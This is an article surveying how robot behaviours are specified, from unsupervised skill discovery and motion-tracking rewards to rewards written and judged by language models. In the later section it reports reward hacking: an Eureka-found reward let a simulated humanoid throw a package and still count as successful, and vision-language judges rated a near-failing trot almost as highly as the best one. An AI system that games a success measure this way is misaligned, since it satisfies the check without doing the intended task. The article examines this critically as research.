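Even with penalties, a discovery reward can be high while the behaviours are dull. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped with 100 skill codes. They first used a single discriminator, as in DIAYN, and gave it the robot's velocities, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds. This version's reward rose faster than any other's, but most of its skills were motionless poses.

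With 100 codes, the highest possible reward is log 100, or about 4.6 per time step. A robot that holds a different pose for each code can get nearly all of it while standing still, because the joint angles alone identify the code. Cui and colleagues therefore use three discriminators and average their rewards. One receives only velocities, another only tilt, and the last only joint angles and speeds. If the robot holds 100 different poses with its body level, the joint discriminator still gives a reward of 4.6, but the other two can't do better than chance and give zero. The average is about 1.5, so to get more, the robot must also vary its movement and tilt.

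To compare the versions, the researchers ran every skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each velocity and tilt measurement into 50 bins, and calculated the share of bins the robot visited.

| Discriminators | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One, with velocities | 42.9% |
| One, with velocities and tilt | 49.6% |
| One, with everything | 22.2% |
| Three, with separate measurements | 58.7% |

The gain over the best single discriminator is 9.1 percentage points, a relative gain of 18.3%. The motionless poses differ in their joint angles, which the measure leaves out, so it understates how varied the third version was. The measure is a fairer test of the second version, whose discriminator received every measured quantity but still covered less than the three separate discriminators.

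The policy's design also addresses interference between behaviours in a shared network. Six small networks process the same input, and a mathematical step removes any overlap between their outputs before another network blends them. The reward rose faster with this design than with an ordinary network of similar size.

Six penalties keep the movements physically reasonable. They cover vertical speed, roll and pitch rates, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt actions and collisions, much like the penalties in a walking reward. They also influence which behaviours appear, since a penalty on vertical speed discourages hopping. Cui and colleagues report that the skills ran reliably on a real A1, but they give no success rate or number of falls. Their hardware test shows that transfer is possible, but not how many of the 100 skills are safe to use.

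### Discovery as a way to explore

Another approach keeps the task reward and uses discovery to find a way of earning it. In *Skill Discovery as Exploration*, or SDAX, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, trained simulated A1 robots to leap over a 48-centimetre gap, climb a 25-centimetre platform and crawl under a bar 29 centimetres high. The task reward mainly asks the robot to move forward and stay up. It says nothing about crouching or jumping. The full reward is

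r = task reward + λ × diversity reward

Here the diversity reward usually comes from METRA. The robot keeps walking into the obstacle if λ is too small, and explores without solving the task if λ is too large. The training program therefore raises λ when the gradients of the two rewards agree and lowers it when they conflict. On the leaping task, λ started at 10 and fell during training, and adjusting it this way worked better than any of four fixed values between 0.01 and 10.

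Robots trained only on diversity failed to learn useful skills, even though Rho and colleagues gave them their forward position as a hint. Adding the diversity reward to the task reward worked better than the task reward alone or a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. METRA also beat DIAYN here, because DIAYN's reward levels off once the behaviours differ slightly.

Rho and colleagues measured the share of randomly drawn skill codes that solved each task, and found that it rose during training.

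| Task | Early in training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 43.1% | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| Climb | 31.0% | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| Crawl | 20.1% | 54.7% | 59.9% |

Rho and colleagues call this "positive collapse", because nobody has to search for the right code afterwards. But a random code still fails in about a third of climbs and two fifths of crawls. The collapse also makes it harder to give a robot many behaviours, since all the codes move towards one solution. They trained a separate policy for each obstacle, so SDAX makes it easier to specify one difficult behaviour but doesn't solve the problem of combining several.

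After further training with sensor noise and varied physics, a real A1 leapt over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed the 25-centimetre platform and crawled under a 27-centimetre bar. A motion-capture system supplied its position and speed, which a robot outside the laboratory would have to estimate.

The hardest task, a jump off a vertical wall, needed more help. When rewarded for staying close to a path that someone had drawn for its body, the simulated robot reached the wall but crashed on its back. Rho and colleagues then told the discovery method to vary roll, pitch and yaw. The robot found the orientation it needed to kick off the wall and land, and its return rose from about 5.0 to 9.5. This worked only after a person had recognised that the path was missing the robot's orientation.

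### Practising on the robot itself

Training on hardware avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but somebody normally has to carry the robot back to its starting point after every attempt. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) addresses this problem with a simulated six-legged robot. A learned model predicted where each new behaviour would take the robot, and the program tried only those predicted to end inside a safe area. If the robot strayed outside, the program chose a known behaviour to bring it back. In 10,000 trials in a circle of 2-metre radius, the robot needed no resets, compared with 54 for ordinary quality-diversity.

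In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a real robot, a 3D-printed quadruped called Qutee. It practised for two hours without a simulator or a human supervisor and learned enough ways of walking to get through a maze. The ability to return to the safe area was essential, because without it the robot managed about 100 trials on average before leaving the training zone, compared with 600 for the full method. Removing the predictive model instead allowed 1,400 trials without worsening the maze results, although more trials also mean more wear on the robot. Smith and colleagues had drawn the safe zones and restricted the joints to stop the legs hitting the body and make the robot less likely to flip over.

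URSA, the system in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Imperial College London), learns the behaviour descriptor as well. It trained a real Unitree A1 on five hours of experience. At 20 actions a second, that is at most 360,000 steps, compared with 2 million in GenDa's shortest test. URSA needs so little real experience because it learns a model of the robot and trains mostly on that model's predictions.

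A network compresses the robot's joint angles and torso height into two numbers, and a skill is the average of those numbers over time. A limping walk and a low crawl, for example, are different points on a two-dimensional map. The input doesn't include speeds, so a gait and its reverse, which pass through the same poses, have the same average. The reward therefore has to determine which one the robot learns.

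URSA stores 4,096 points that the robot has reached in safe states. Whenever it adds a point, it removes one of the two that lie closest together, which keeps the collection spread out. It draws the codes for practice from around these points, so most of the requested skills are physically possible. URSA then trains the policy to maximise reward for each code while staying near the requested point and within a safety limit.

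People wrote both the reward and the limit. The reward pays for an upright body and, once the body is upright enough, adds

5 × forward speed − 0.5 × sideways speed − 0.5 × turning speed

with small penalties for effort and jerky movement. "Upright enough" means a score above 0.7, and the same threshold defines the safe states. This guards against falls but not against a leg hitting an obstacle. People also still had to put the robot back when it walked out of the training area.

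### Learned skills on a damaged robot

The main test of URSA was whether its variety of skills helps when a joint or a whole leg stops working. The program starts with predictions of how well 512 skills will do, tries one on the damaged robot, updates the predictions and picks another, for eight trials. The test compared URSA with DayDreamer, which uses the same kind of learned model but has only one way of walking, and with DOMiNiC, which learns eight policies and requires each to earn at least 90% of the best policy's return.

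URSA did best in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones. It did well when an upper-leg joint failed, and the real robot recovered within eight trials when its back-left leg was damaged. DayDreamer's single gait got much worse when the front legs were damaged.

DOMiNiC did better than URSA in simulation when whole legs failed. All eight of its policies walked well before the damage, whereas URSA's collection includes many skills that hardly move the robot. URSA's skills also share one network, and some depend on the same legs, so one broken leg can impair many skills at once. On the real robot, DayDreamer did better when the back-right leg failed. These cases suggest that a few strong alternatives can be more useful than hundreds of varied ones, at least after severe damage.

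The real-world results are the median of only two training runs, which is too few to say how often URSA would win. They also measure return after damage, not how many times the robot fell while learning. Still, URSA is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn varied behaviours on real hardware in an afternoon and then use them.

The sensor data chosen for the two-number map affects what the robot can recover from. If the designer leaves out data from the back legs' joints, the robot will probably learn fewer ways to use those legs and cope worse when one breaks. According to *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, it is hard to predict which sensor data a later task will need.

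### What people still supplied

| System | State variables that should vary | Style terms | Penalties and physical limits | Safe states | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Divide, Discover, Deploy* | Parts of the body's state, with a discovery method for each | Seven | Eight penalties | None, but tipping past 100 degrees ends an attempt | None for the skills; one for navigation |
| URSA | Joint angles and torso height | Upright posture, within the reward | Sideways motion, turning, effort, jerky movement | Upright score above 0.7 | Forward speed |
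| Cui and colleagues | Three groups of measurements | None | Six penalties | None | None |
| SDAX | Height, forward speed or orientation, depending on the task | None | Torque and joint limits | None | Speed, heading and staying up; a drawn path for the wall jump |
| Smith and colleagues | Final position | None | Restricted joint ranges | Exploration and recovery zones | Facing the right way at the end of a curved path |

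The systems in this table learn skills "without a reward function" only in the sense that nobody wrote a separate reward for each behaviour. The phrase comes from the DIAYN paper's subtitle, and later work often describes skill discovery in similar terms. URSA and SDAX both use a task reward, and Smith and colleagues use a fitness function for the same purpose. Garrabé and colleagues note that experts usually write such functions by trial and error for each new skill.

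The other two systems use no task reward during discovery, but they involve reward design too. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* has 15 hand-weighted terms for style and penalties, compared with nine in the whole walking reward that Rudin and colleagues wrote for an earlier ANYmal. Its discovery stage could fairly be described as "without task rewards", but "without rewards" would leave out the terms that did most to make the robot safe.

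The work now grows differently. Those 15 terms cover walking, turning, ducking and pitching together, and a new body height needs no new formula. But for a new kind of behaviour, someone has to choose another variable and a discovery method for it, and even that wasn't enough for boxes and individual feet. A new hazard, such as an obstacle, probably needs a new term.

Discovery also saves less work than it seems to when compared with Margolis and Agrawal's controller, which lets the operator set body height in centimetres. Discovery spares the designer one reward term for height, but the operator must then try codes to find the crouch that fits under the pipe. Discovery has a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance which movement will work, as with the wall jump or a broken leg.

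## Can recorded motion replace per-behaviour rewards?

With a recording of a person crouching, an operator doesn't have to search for the right skill code, because the recording shows the behaviour in detail. In *motion tracking*, the robot learns to copy recordings, and its reward mainly measures how closely it follows them. The same reward formula works for a bow, a dance and a deep squat. The recording replaces the input x and specifies which behaviour the robot should perform.

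### One reward for many recordings

In *MAPO*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on two public collections of human movement, AMASS and LAFAN1. At each step, the policy receives the robot's state and the upcoming poses from a recording. The full reward has eight terms.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of body parts, relative to the pelvis | exp(−error²/0.05²) | 20 |
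| Orientations of body parts | exp(−error²/0.4²) | 1 |
| Speeds of body parts | exp(−error²/1.0) | 1 |
| Turning speeds of body parts | exp(−error²/3.14²) | 1 |
| Orientation of the pelvis | exp(−error²/0.4²) | 1 |
| Change in action | −change² | 0.2 |
| Joints beyond their limits | −number of joints | 10 |
| Contact by parts other than ankles and wrists | −number of contacts | 0.1 |

The first five terms reward the robot for matching the recording, and a perfect copy earns 24 per step. The other three are penalties like those designers use for walking. That makes eight terms, compared with the nine that Rudin and colleagues wrote for walking alone.

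Lim and colleagues still had to tune the reward. With their tolerance of 0.05 metres, the position term drops quickly as body parts move out of place. It gives 7.4 of a possible 20 if every part is off by 5 centimetres, and only 0.4 at 10 centimetres. With the gentler setting of an earlier tracker, BeyondMimic, the robot tended to stop halfway through deep squats and bows. A change like this affects every behaviour, so an expert makes it once for the whole collection.

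### More data and larger networks

A tracker is most useful if it can also copy recordings outside its training data. In *Humanoid-GPT*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this ability grows with the amount of training data. They combined public collections, movement estimated from videos and their own recordings. A program then *retargeted* each recording, converting the person's movement into angles for the G1's 29 joints. They also added faster and slower copies, which increased the collection from roughly 400 million frames to 2 billion.

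One policy could not easily learn all the recorded movements by trial and error, so Qi and colleagues sorted the recordings into groups of similar movements and trained about 384 teacher policies, one per group. They then trained a single network to copy the teachers. While the network controls a simulated robot, it learns to match the action the relevant teacher would take in the same situation.

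The table shows results on recordings from AMASS that the network had not trained on.

| Training frames | Network size (parameters) | Recordings tracked without a fall | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.7 million | 83.3% | 63 mm |
| 20 million | 5.7 million | 86.0% | 46 mm |
| 200 million | 22.1 million | 88.3% | 45 mm |
| 2 billion | 22.1 million | 90.4% | 41 mm |
| 2 billion | 80.4 million | 92.6% | 41 mm |

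When the network stayed the same size, ten times more data raised the success rate by two to three percentage points. Another tenfold increase would be hard, because this collection already includes most of the widely used public ones. Scaling up also required expert work, since Qi and colleagues had to redesign parts of the reward and retune training to keep it stable.

In tests on a real G1 robot with four dances that were not in the training data, the medium-sized network's joint angles were off by 5.4 degrees on average, compared with 5.8 to 6.5 degrees for three earlier trackers.

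Lim and colleagues worked on how to train the network instead of enlarging the collection. Their policy contains six subnetworks that each propose an action, and a *router* that weights the proposals. PPO, the standard training algorithm, limits how far one update can change the policy's output, but it doesn't limit changes to the proposals and weights separately. Suppose new proposals raise a joint's target by 3 degrees and new weights lower it by 3. The output stays the same, so PPO allows the update even though both parts have changed a lot. If both changes raise the target by 3 degrees, the output moves by 6, and PPO may block an update that is acceptable for each part separately. Their method, MAPO, measures the change in each part while holding the other at its old value.

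| Training method | Success on training recordings | Success on new recordings | Position error on new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network, PPO | 81.8% | 84.4% | 86 mm |
| Six subnetworks, PPO | 83.4% | 82.8% | 94 mm |
| Six subnetworks, MAPO | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85 mm |

Across three training runs, MAPO had a higher success rate than PPO with six subnetworks on the training recordings (87.0% against 82.9%). On new recordings, MAPO beat the ordinary network by only about one percentage point, in a single run. These success rates can't be compared with those of Qi and colleagues, because the tests differ. Here a robot succeeds if its average position error never reaches 50 centimetres, which is too loose a standard for a robot working next to a person or under a pipe.

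The tested policy also received information that a real robot can't measure, such as its exact speed. Lim and colleagues trained a second network to copy the policy without that information, and a real G1 then performed squats and bows. They report no success rate for the real robot.

### Rewarding natural movement

Whenever a tracker moves, it needs a motion to follow, which can come from a stored recording, a live performer or a motion generator. In tennis, no single stored swing fits every incoming ball. A *motion prior* instead learns from recordings what natural movement looks like and rewards the robot for moving that way. A separate task reward specifies what the robot should achieve.

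Adversarial motion priors, introduced in 2021, use a discriminator that predicts whether a movement comes from the recordings or from the robot, whereas DIAYN's discriminator predicts which skill the robot is performing. The robot earns reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as recorded. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, so each new policy needs a new discriminator.

In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) took a discriminator trained on one walking task and reused it, unchanged, on another. The resulting movements were further from the recordings than those of a robot with no prior.

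Their own method, the Flow-Matching Motion Prior, trains a model on recordings once and then leaves it fixed. During policy training, the program takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement and mixes in random noise:

mixture = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × robot's movement

The model removes the noise in four steps, producing a similar but more natural movement. The reward is highest when the robot's movement matches this corrected version. If τ is close to 1, the correction changes almost nothing and the robot learns little from it. If τ is close to 0, the corrected version is largely unrelated to the robot's movement.

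The model can also take the situation as input. For tennis, this is the point where the racket should meet the ball, the direction the ball should leave in and the time until contact. The training data were 500 strokes reconstructed from video. In simulation, one policy had to play both forehands and backhands.

| Reward used in training | Balls hit | Hit with the requested stroke | Distance from recorded movement |
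|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8% | 2% | 311 |
| With FMP, situation not given | 7% | 6% | 32 |
| With FMP, situation given | 81% | 48% | 15 |
| With an adversarial prior, situation given | 59% | 34% | 6 |
| With SMP, situation given | 80% | 38% | 18 |

(SMP is an earlier prior that also stays fixed. A distance of 1 is the distance between two sets of recordings.)

Giving the prior information about the situation made more difference than changing the type of prior. The task reward for hitting the ball applies only within about a tenth of a second of contact, so a robot exploring at random rarely receives it. A prior that is given the ball's arrival time can reward the backswing too. The same approach raised success at carrying a box to a target from 43% to 83%, with only five minutes of recordings.

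People still wrote a task reward for each activity, and tennis and box carrying have separate policies. The motion prior replaces the reward terms that describe how to move, which are often the hardest to write. It also adds a setting to tune, τ. At 0.2, tennis policies played both strokes fairly evenly, but at 0.8 most settled on the forehand. The prior corrects whatever the robot is already doing, so it can strengthen one behaviour and weaken another.

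The policies worked on a real G1 without further training, although cameras in the room had to track the robot, the box and the ball. Cheng and colleagues do not give success rates for the real robot.

### How a new reward becomes a code

A *behaviour foundation model* is meant to let one policy follow a new reward, goal or recording without more training. One way to build such a model is with *forward-backward representations*, which represent the states a behaviour leads to separately from the reward for each state.

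An example robot has three states: standing, crouching and lying down. It starts standing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows how many times it visits each state after its first action, with later visits discounted.

| Behaviour | Standing | Crouching | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay standing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Crouch and stay there | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Crouch, then lie down | 0 | 1 | 9 |

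To find the value of a behaviour, we multiply the visits to each state by that state's reward and add the results. Suppose the reward is 1 for crouching, −1 for lying down and 0 for standing. The three behaviours are then worth 0, 10 and −8, so the robot should crouch and stay there. If we later change the reward to 1 for lying down and 0 for everything else, the values become 0, 0 and 9. The visits haven't changed, so the robot doesn't need to practise again.

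A real humanoid has far too many states for such a table. Two neural networks therefore learn a compressed version of it:

visits to state s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

F is the forward map. It encodes where the robot will go if it takes action a in state s and then continues with the behaviour that has code z. B is the backward map, which encodes a state as a possible destination. The dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and ρ is how common the state is in the training data. Multiplying the visits by the reward r and adding over all states gives

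value ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = average of r(s′) × B(s′) over the data

The code z_r contains everything the policy needs to know about the new reward.

In the small example, each state makes up a third of the data. Let B be (3, 0, 0) for standing, (0, 3, 0) for crouching and (0, 0, 3) for lying down. F is then simply a row of the table. The reward of 1 for crouching and −1 for lying down gives

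z_r = [0 × (3, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 3, 0) − 1 × (0, 0, 3)] / 3 = (0, 1, −1)

Crouching and then lying down has F = (0, 1, 9), so its value is 1 − 9 = −8, as before.

The code for a goal is even simpler, because it is B of the target state. For crouching, the code is (0, 3, 0), and the three behaviours score 0, 30 and 3. For a recording, the program adds up the codes of the next few poses and updates the result as the recording plays.

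During training, the program draws many codes z and trains the policy to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z) · z. This prepares the policy for a wide range of rewards before anyone has written one.

Compression can remove distinctions that someone later needs. If B had only two numbers and gave standing and crouching the same code, a reward for either would produce the same z_r, and no prompt could separate them. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested codes of different lengths on a humanoid. The tracking error was 1.40 with 32 numbers and 0.98 with 256. Longer codes tracked slightly better, but with 1,024 numbers the robot followed new rewards less well.

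### BFM-Zero on a real humanoid

Li and colleagues used 256 numbers for BFM-Zero, which they trained in simulation and then ran on a real G1. The training data were 40 long recordings from LAFAN1, totalling 2.4 hours. A discriminator kept the robot's behaviour close to human movement, as in adversarial motion priors.

All behaviours also shared six hand-written penalties. They applied to joints near their limits (weight 10), rolled ankles (4), slipping feet (2), contact between the robot's own parts (1), tilted feet (0.4) and abrupt actions (0.1). Removing them made little difference in simulation, and some scores improved. On the real robot, removing them caused severe instability, because the policy placed its feet less precisely and used large commands that the simulator didn't model accurately.

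Tracking is the only ability that Li and colleagues measured on the real robot. Over six recordings, the tracking error was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in simulation with varied physics. Both figures combine the errors of all 29 joints. If the error were spread evenly, each joint would be off by about 12 degrees on the real robot and 9 in simulation.

The real robot received a series of target poses in random order. It settled close to each one, even when a pose was physically impossible, and moved smoothly between them, although nobody had designed the transitions. If this holds up in larger tests, engineers may not have to work on every switch between behaviours. In simulation, the pose error was 1.10 for poses from the training recordings and 1.47 for poses from another collection.

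The tests of new rewards were harder. Li and colleagues wrote 24 rewards for standing, walking, turning, sitting, crouching, raising the arms and combinations of these. Each gives at most 1 per step, so the maximum score over a 500-step test is 500. BFM-Zero averaged 222 in simulation. An idealised version, which received the simulator's full information and faced no variation in physics, averaged 299. On the real robot, they showed a selection of these behaviours, including walking with a lowered body. Adding two rewards made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. These demonstrations show that one controller can produce many behaviours on hardware, but they don't measure how often it fails.

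### From training to prompting

With a model like this, nobody has to write a reward for each behaviour before training. But if the operator wants something that no recording or target pose shows, an expert still has to write a reward to prompt the model when the robot is in use.

The expert has less work to do because the recordings already encourage balanced, human-like movement, so the reward can be short. One of the crouching rewards mainly favours states with the pelvis about 25 centimetres off the ground. The program turns this reward into a code by scoring 400,000 stored states and taking an average, without a new training run. An expert who dislikes the result can change the reward and try again.

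A short reward can still omit something important. For example, a reward based only on pelvis height does not depend on where the head is, so a humanoid that has to pass under a pipe may need another term. An operator who writes a reward on the spot may also be less likely to test it.

The calculation can also go wrong, because the stored states are a random sample and a different sample gives a slightly different code. When Li and colleagues repeated the calculation, the codes for walking slowly worked consistently, but a few of the codes for standing still did very badly. A careful operator would test a code in simulation and save it. The source of the stored states also matters. States from the recordings gave better codes for ordinary walking, while states from the robot's own practice worked better for turning, crouching and walking low.

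Some prompts need more work. With an extra 4 kilograms on its body, the real robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within 5 seconds. A program then searched for a better code in simulation, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds with the network unchanged. For this search, Li and colleagues had to write another reward term, for keeping the foot at least 15 centimetres up without touching anything.

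### Variations on a recording

Recordings can also guide skill discovery. DIAYN and METRA struggle with a detailed humanoid because it can move its joints in many useless ways. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* starts with 20 recordings of walking, running, sidestepping, walking backwards and punching. A network learns to place the poses from each recording close together on a sphere, with a different direction for each recording.

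The robot then trains with a version of DIAYN's reward:

r = constant + κ × (direction of the current pose · z)

When z is the direction of a recording, the discovery reward is highest if the robot's poses match that recording, so the robot learns to imitate it. For any other direction, the robot has to find a movement of its own. The same policy is trained on both tasks, which helps keep the new movements close in style to the recorded ones.

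The data contained only one sidestep, to the right, but the simulated humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts and to aim punches at new targets. This helped it reach points anywhere in a 20-by-20-metre area while sidestepping or walking backwards. It was the only tested system that consistently kept to the requested style. Meta-Motivo, an earlier forward-backward model for simulated characters, for example, walked backwards to goals behind it but forwards to goals in front.

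People supplied 20 motion recordings, and the robot worked out some of the movements between and around them. It has not yet learned to combine behaviours, for example by punching while walking, and all the results come from simulation.

### What recordings leave out

Motion tracking makes a new behaviour very easy to add if someone has already recorded it. If nobody has, the effort depends on the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues needed only 24 minutes of tennis data, including mirrored copies. Humanoid-GPT took about 15,000 GPU-hours, four fifths of them for the teacher policies. But neither study reports how many hours people spent recording, cleaning and checking the data, so that labour is hard to compare with the months experts say they spend tuning rewards.

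Adapting recorded motion for a robot can remove useful behaviours. Qi and colleagues filtered out recordings that involve objects, including sitting on chairs and climbing stairs, because their simulated robot trains in an empty scene. An inspection robot may well need to climb stairs. Hu and colleagues taught a humanoid to sit, but they used material prepared for that skill.

Lim and colleagues did not filter their data by hand, and some of the recorded movements may be impossible for the robot. One of their six subnetworks became active mainly during falls that the robot couldn't avoid. This specialization may protect the other subnetworks during training, but it doesn't prevent the falls.

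Human recordings suit robots with a human shape. The real-robot results here all come from the G1, though Li and colleagues also trained a second humanoid, the Booster T1, in simulation with the same settings. A four-legged robot has no obvious equivalent of a human crouch. Motion priors exist for quadrupeds too, but the examples have to come from another source, such as an animal, an animator or an existing controller. For the Go1, adding a body-height command is probably easier.

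Recordings also contain little information about what is unsafe, because they show what a person did but not which movements the person avoided or why. A recording of someone walking across an empty studio doesn't show how far to stay from a table. LAFAN1 includes people falling and getting up, and a tracker earns reward for copying the fall, even though a deliberate fall that leaves a person unhurt can break a humanoid.

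The hand-written penalties only partly make up for this. MAPO's reward subtracts 0.1 for a forbidden contact and gives 24 for perfect tracking. If a recording shows a person kneeling, the robot therefore gets more reward by putting its knee on the floor, as it should. But the penalty is the same if the knee hits a bystander, and it is less than half a percent of the reward for perfect tracking.

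## Can language models write or judge the reward?

Someone without a recording of a crouch can still describe one in a sentence. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can turn that sentence into reward code within seconds. Checking whether the reward produces the intended behaviour takes much longer.

### The loop that Eureka introduced

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the cycle of writing, training and adjusting that reward designers follow by hand. The user supplies a task description, the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward can measure, and a separate measure of success. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. The program trains a policy with each one, scores the policies with the success measure and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. It then gives GPT-4 a text record of that policy's training, which lists the value of every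 reward term at intervals, and GPT-4 uses the record to write 16 revisions.

The term-by-term record matters because a success rate alone doesn't show which term is at fault. The search runs for five rounds, and Ma, Liang and colleagues repeated it five times per task, so one task could require 400 trained policies.

One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target angle. The first version was

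exp(−20 × rotation error) + distance from the nearest fingertip to the object

The second term is a mistake, because it gives the hand more reward for keeping its fingers away from the object. After revision, the reward was

0.5 × exp(−30 × rotation error) + 0.3 × exp(−10 × distance) − 0.2 × spin penalty

The distance term now correctly falls from 1 at contact to 0.37 at 10 centimetres. But the new spin penalty is wrong because, above a turning speed of 0.5, it shrinks as the object spins faster. It is zero up to that speed and exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it, so it lowers the reward by 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but by only 0.001 at 1.5. A search can keep a faulty term like this as long as the policy does well on the success measure.

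Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. But Eureka could test hundreds of rewards against the same measure used in the final comparison.

### Searching with a memory

Eureka builds each round only on the best reward from the previous round. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the reward above it. When choosing which reward to revise next, the program favours those whose descendants have scored well and those it has rarely tried. The language model can then change that reward's structure or weights, borrow terms from other successful rewards, reason about the whole chain of revisions, or try something deliberately different.

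The table shows results on four of seven tasks in one simulator, with GPT-4o writing the rewards and 80 candidates per search.

| Simulated task | Expert's reward | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 6.75 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid running | 5.89 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
| Hand turning an object | 8.56 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
| Arm opening a cabinet | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Gao and colleagues also report an average over all seven tasks, on a scale where the expert's reward scores 1 and training on the success measure alone scores 0. RF-Agent averages 2.68, but this includes a score of about 10.7 on the cabinet task, where the expert's reward hardly worked. Without that task, the average is 1.34. On the three tasks with legged robots, RF-Agent beat the experts' rewards by 1% to 17%. The advantage of automatic reward design is therefore smallest for walking and running, where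 experts have had the most practice.

The choice of language model made a large difference. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's average fell from 2.00 to 0.63, well below the experts, while RF-Agent's fell to 1.70. On ten harder tasks for two robot hands, still with GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent generally matched or beat the experts. Eureka's success rate was less than half the experts' on several tasks where the experts' rewards worked well, such as stacking blocks.

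### Judging behaviour from video

A success measure often covers only the end of a task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact. Eureka found a reward that made the robot throw the package, which counted as a success.

Their system, Reward Design Agent, uses a *vision-language model*, a language model that also takes images or video as input. The model, GPT-5, divides the instruction into steps, watches videos of each trained policy and scores every step from 0 to 1, with a written explanation. In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact step 0.5, noted that the hands were barely touching, and changed the reward for pushing to

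reward for moving the box forward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the left hand's contact is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0.1, the robot now earns only a tenth of the pushing reward. Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate from 0 to 1 how well the final videos matched the instruction. Early in the search, the robot reached the target reliably, but its rating was only 0.30. Further revisions raised the rating to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

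Across four humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent averaged a rating of 0.70 and a success rate of 42%. Eureka had a lower rating, 0.47, but a slightly higher success rate. The human-written rewards averaged 0.25 and 8%. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two automatic methods had success rates of 90% and 87%, compared with 74% for the human-written rewards. Video therefore helped most where a robot could reach the goal in an unwanted way. The same company's models designed the rewards and rated the results, which weakens the comparison because they may miss the same flaws.

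*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) checked such ratings against measurements. Its method uses a tree of past rewards and video feedback to search for rewards that produce a particular style of movement, such as a trot. Over seven simulated tasks, three vision-language models rated the method's policies 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. The paper also calculated a score from the simulator's data, which for a trot multiplies survival, speed tracking, foot coordination and smoothness.

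| Method, for a trotting Unitree Go2 | Average rating by models | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

A policy with a measured score below 10% got almost the same model rating as the best policy. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that model ratings alone can't establish that coordination is correct. But the measurements were incomplete too. For an ant robot told to crawl sideways like a crab, an earlier method scored 65% on foot contacts and ROOT scored 48%, yet people who compared videos favoured ROOT over the earlier methods as a group. On three styles of movement, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons.

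The tree and the video both helped. On three tasks, removing the search history cut the average measured score from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%. The trot also worked on a real Go2 robot. Over seven or eight trials per controller, its rhythm was more regular than with the manufacturer's controller or a controller trained on a hand-written reward. However, the manufacturer's controller kept diagonal legs more closely in step on average.

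### Searching without a measure of success

Eureka and RF-Agent both need a person to write the success measure, which can be as hard as writing the reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did without one in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They wanted a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that wins, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the program trained drivers on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the drivers in pairs, and the program ranked them with the Bradley–Terry model, which preference learning also uses. In the main version, one of the researchers wrote comments on the top-ranked driver before the next round.

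The benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long time. A new driver counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers.

| Version | Valid drivers | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One trained per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
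| Five trained per round, comments by a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few written comments from a person therefore improved rule-following more than training five times as many candidates did. GPT-4.1's comparisons were fairly good, matching people's choices 74% of the time, while people agreed with one another 79% of the time. When the model had only video, without data on speed and position, its agreement with people fell to 63%.

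The same system produced drivers that race in reverse or drift through corners, behaviours nobody had trained in this game before. Each took a single search, and people judged the results by eye. This is good evidence that training an unusual behaviour doesn't have to take weeks of expert work.

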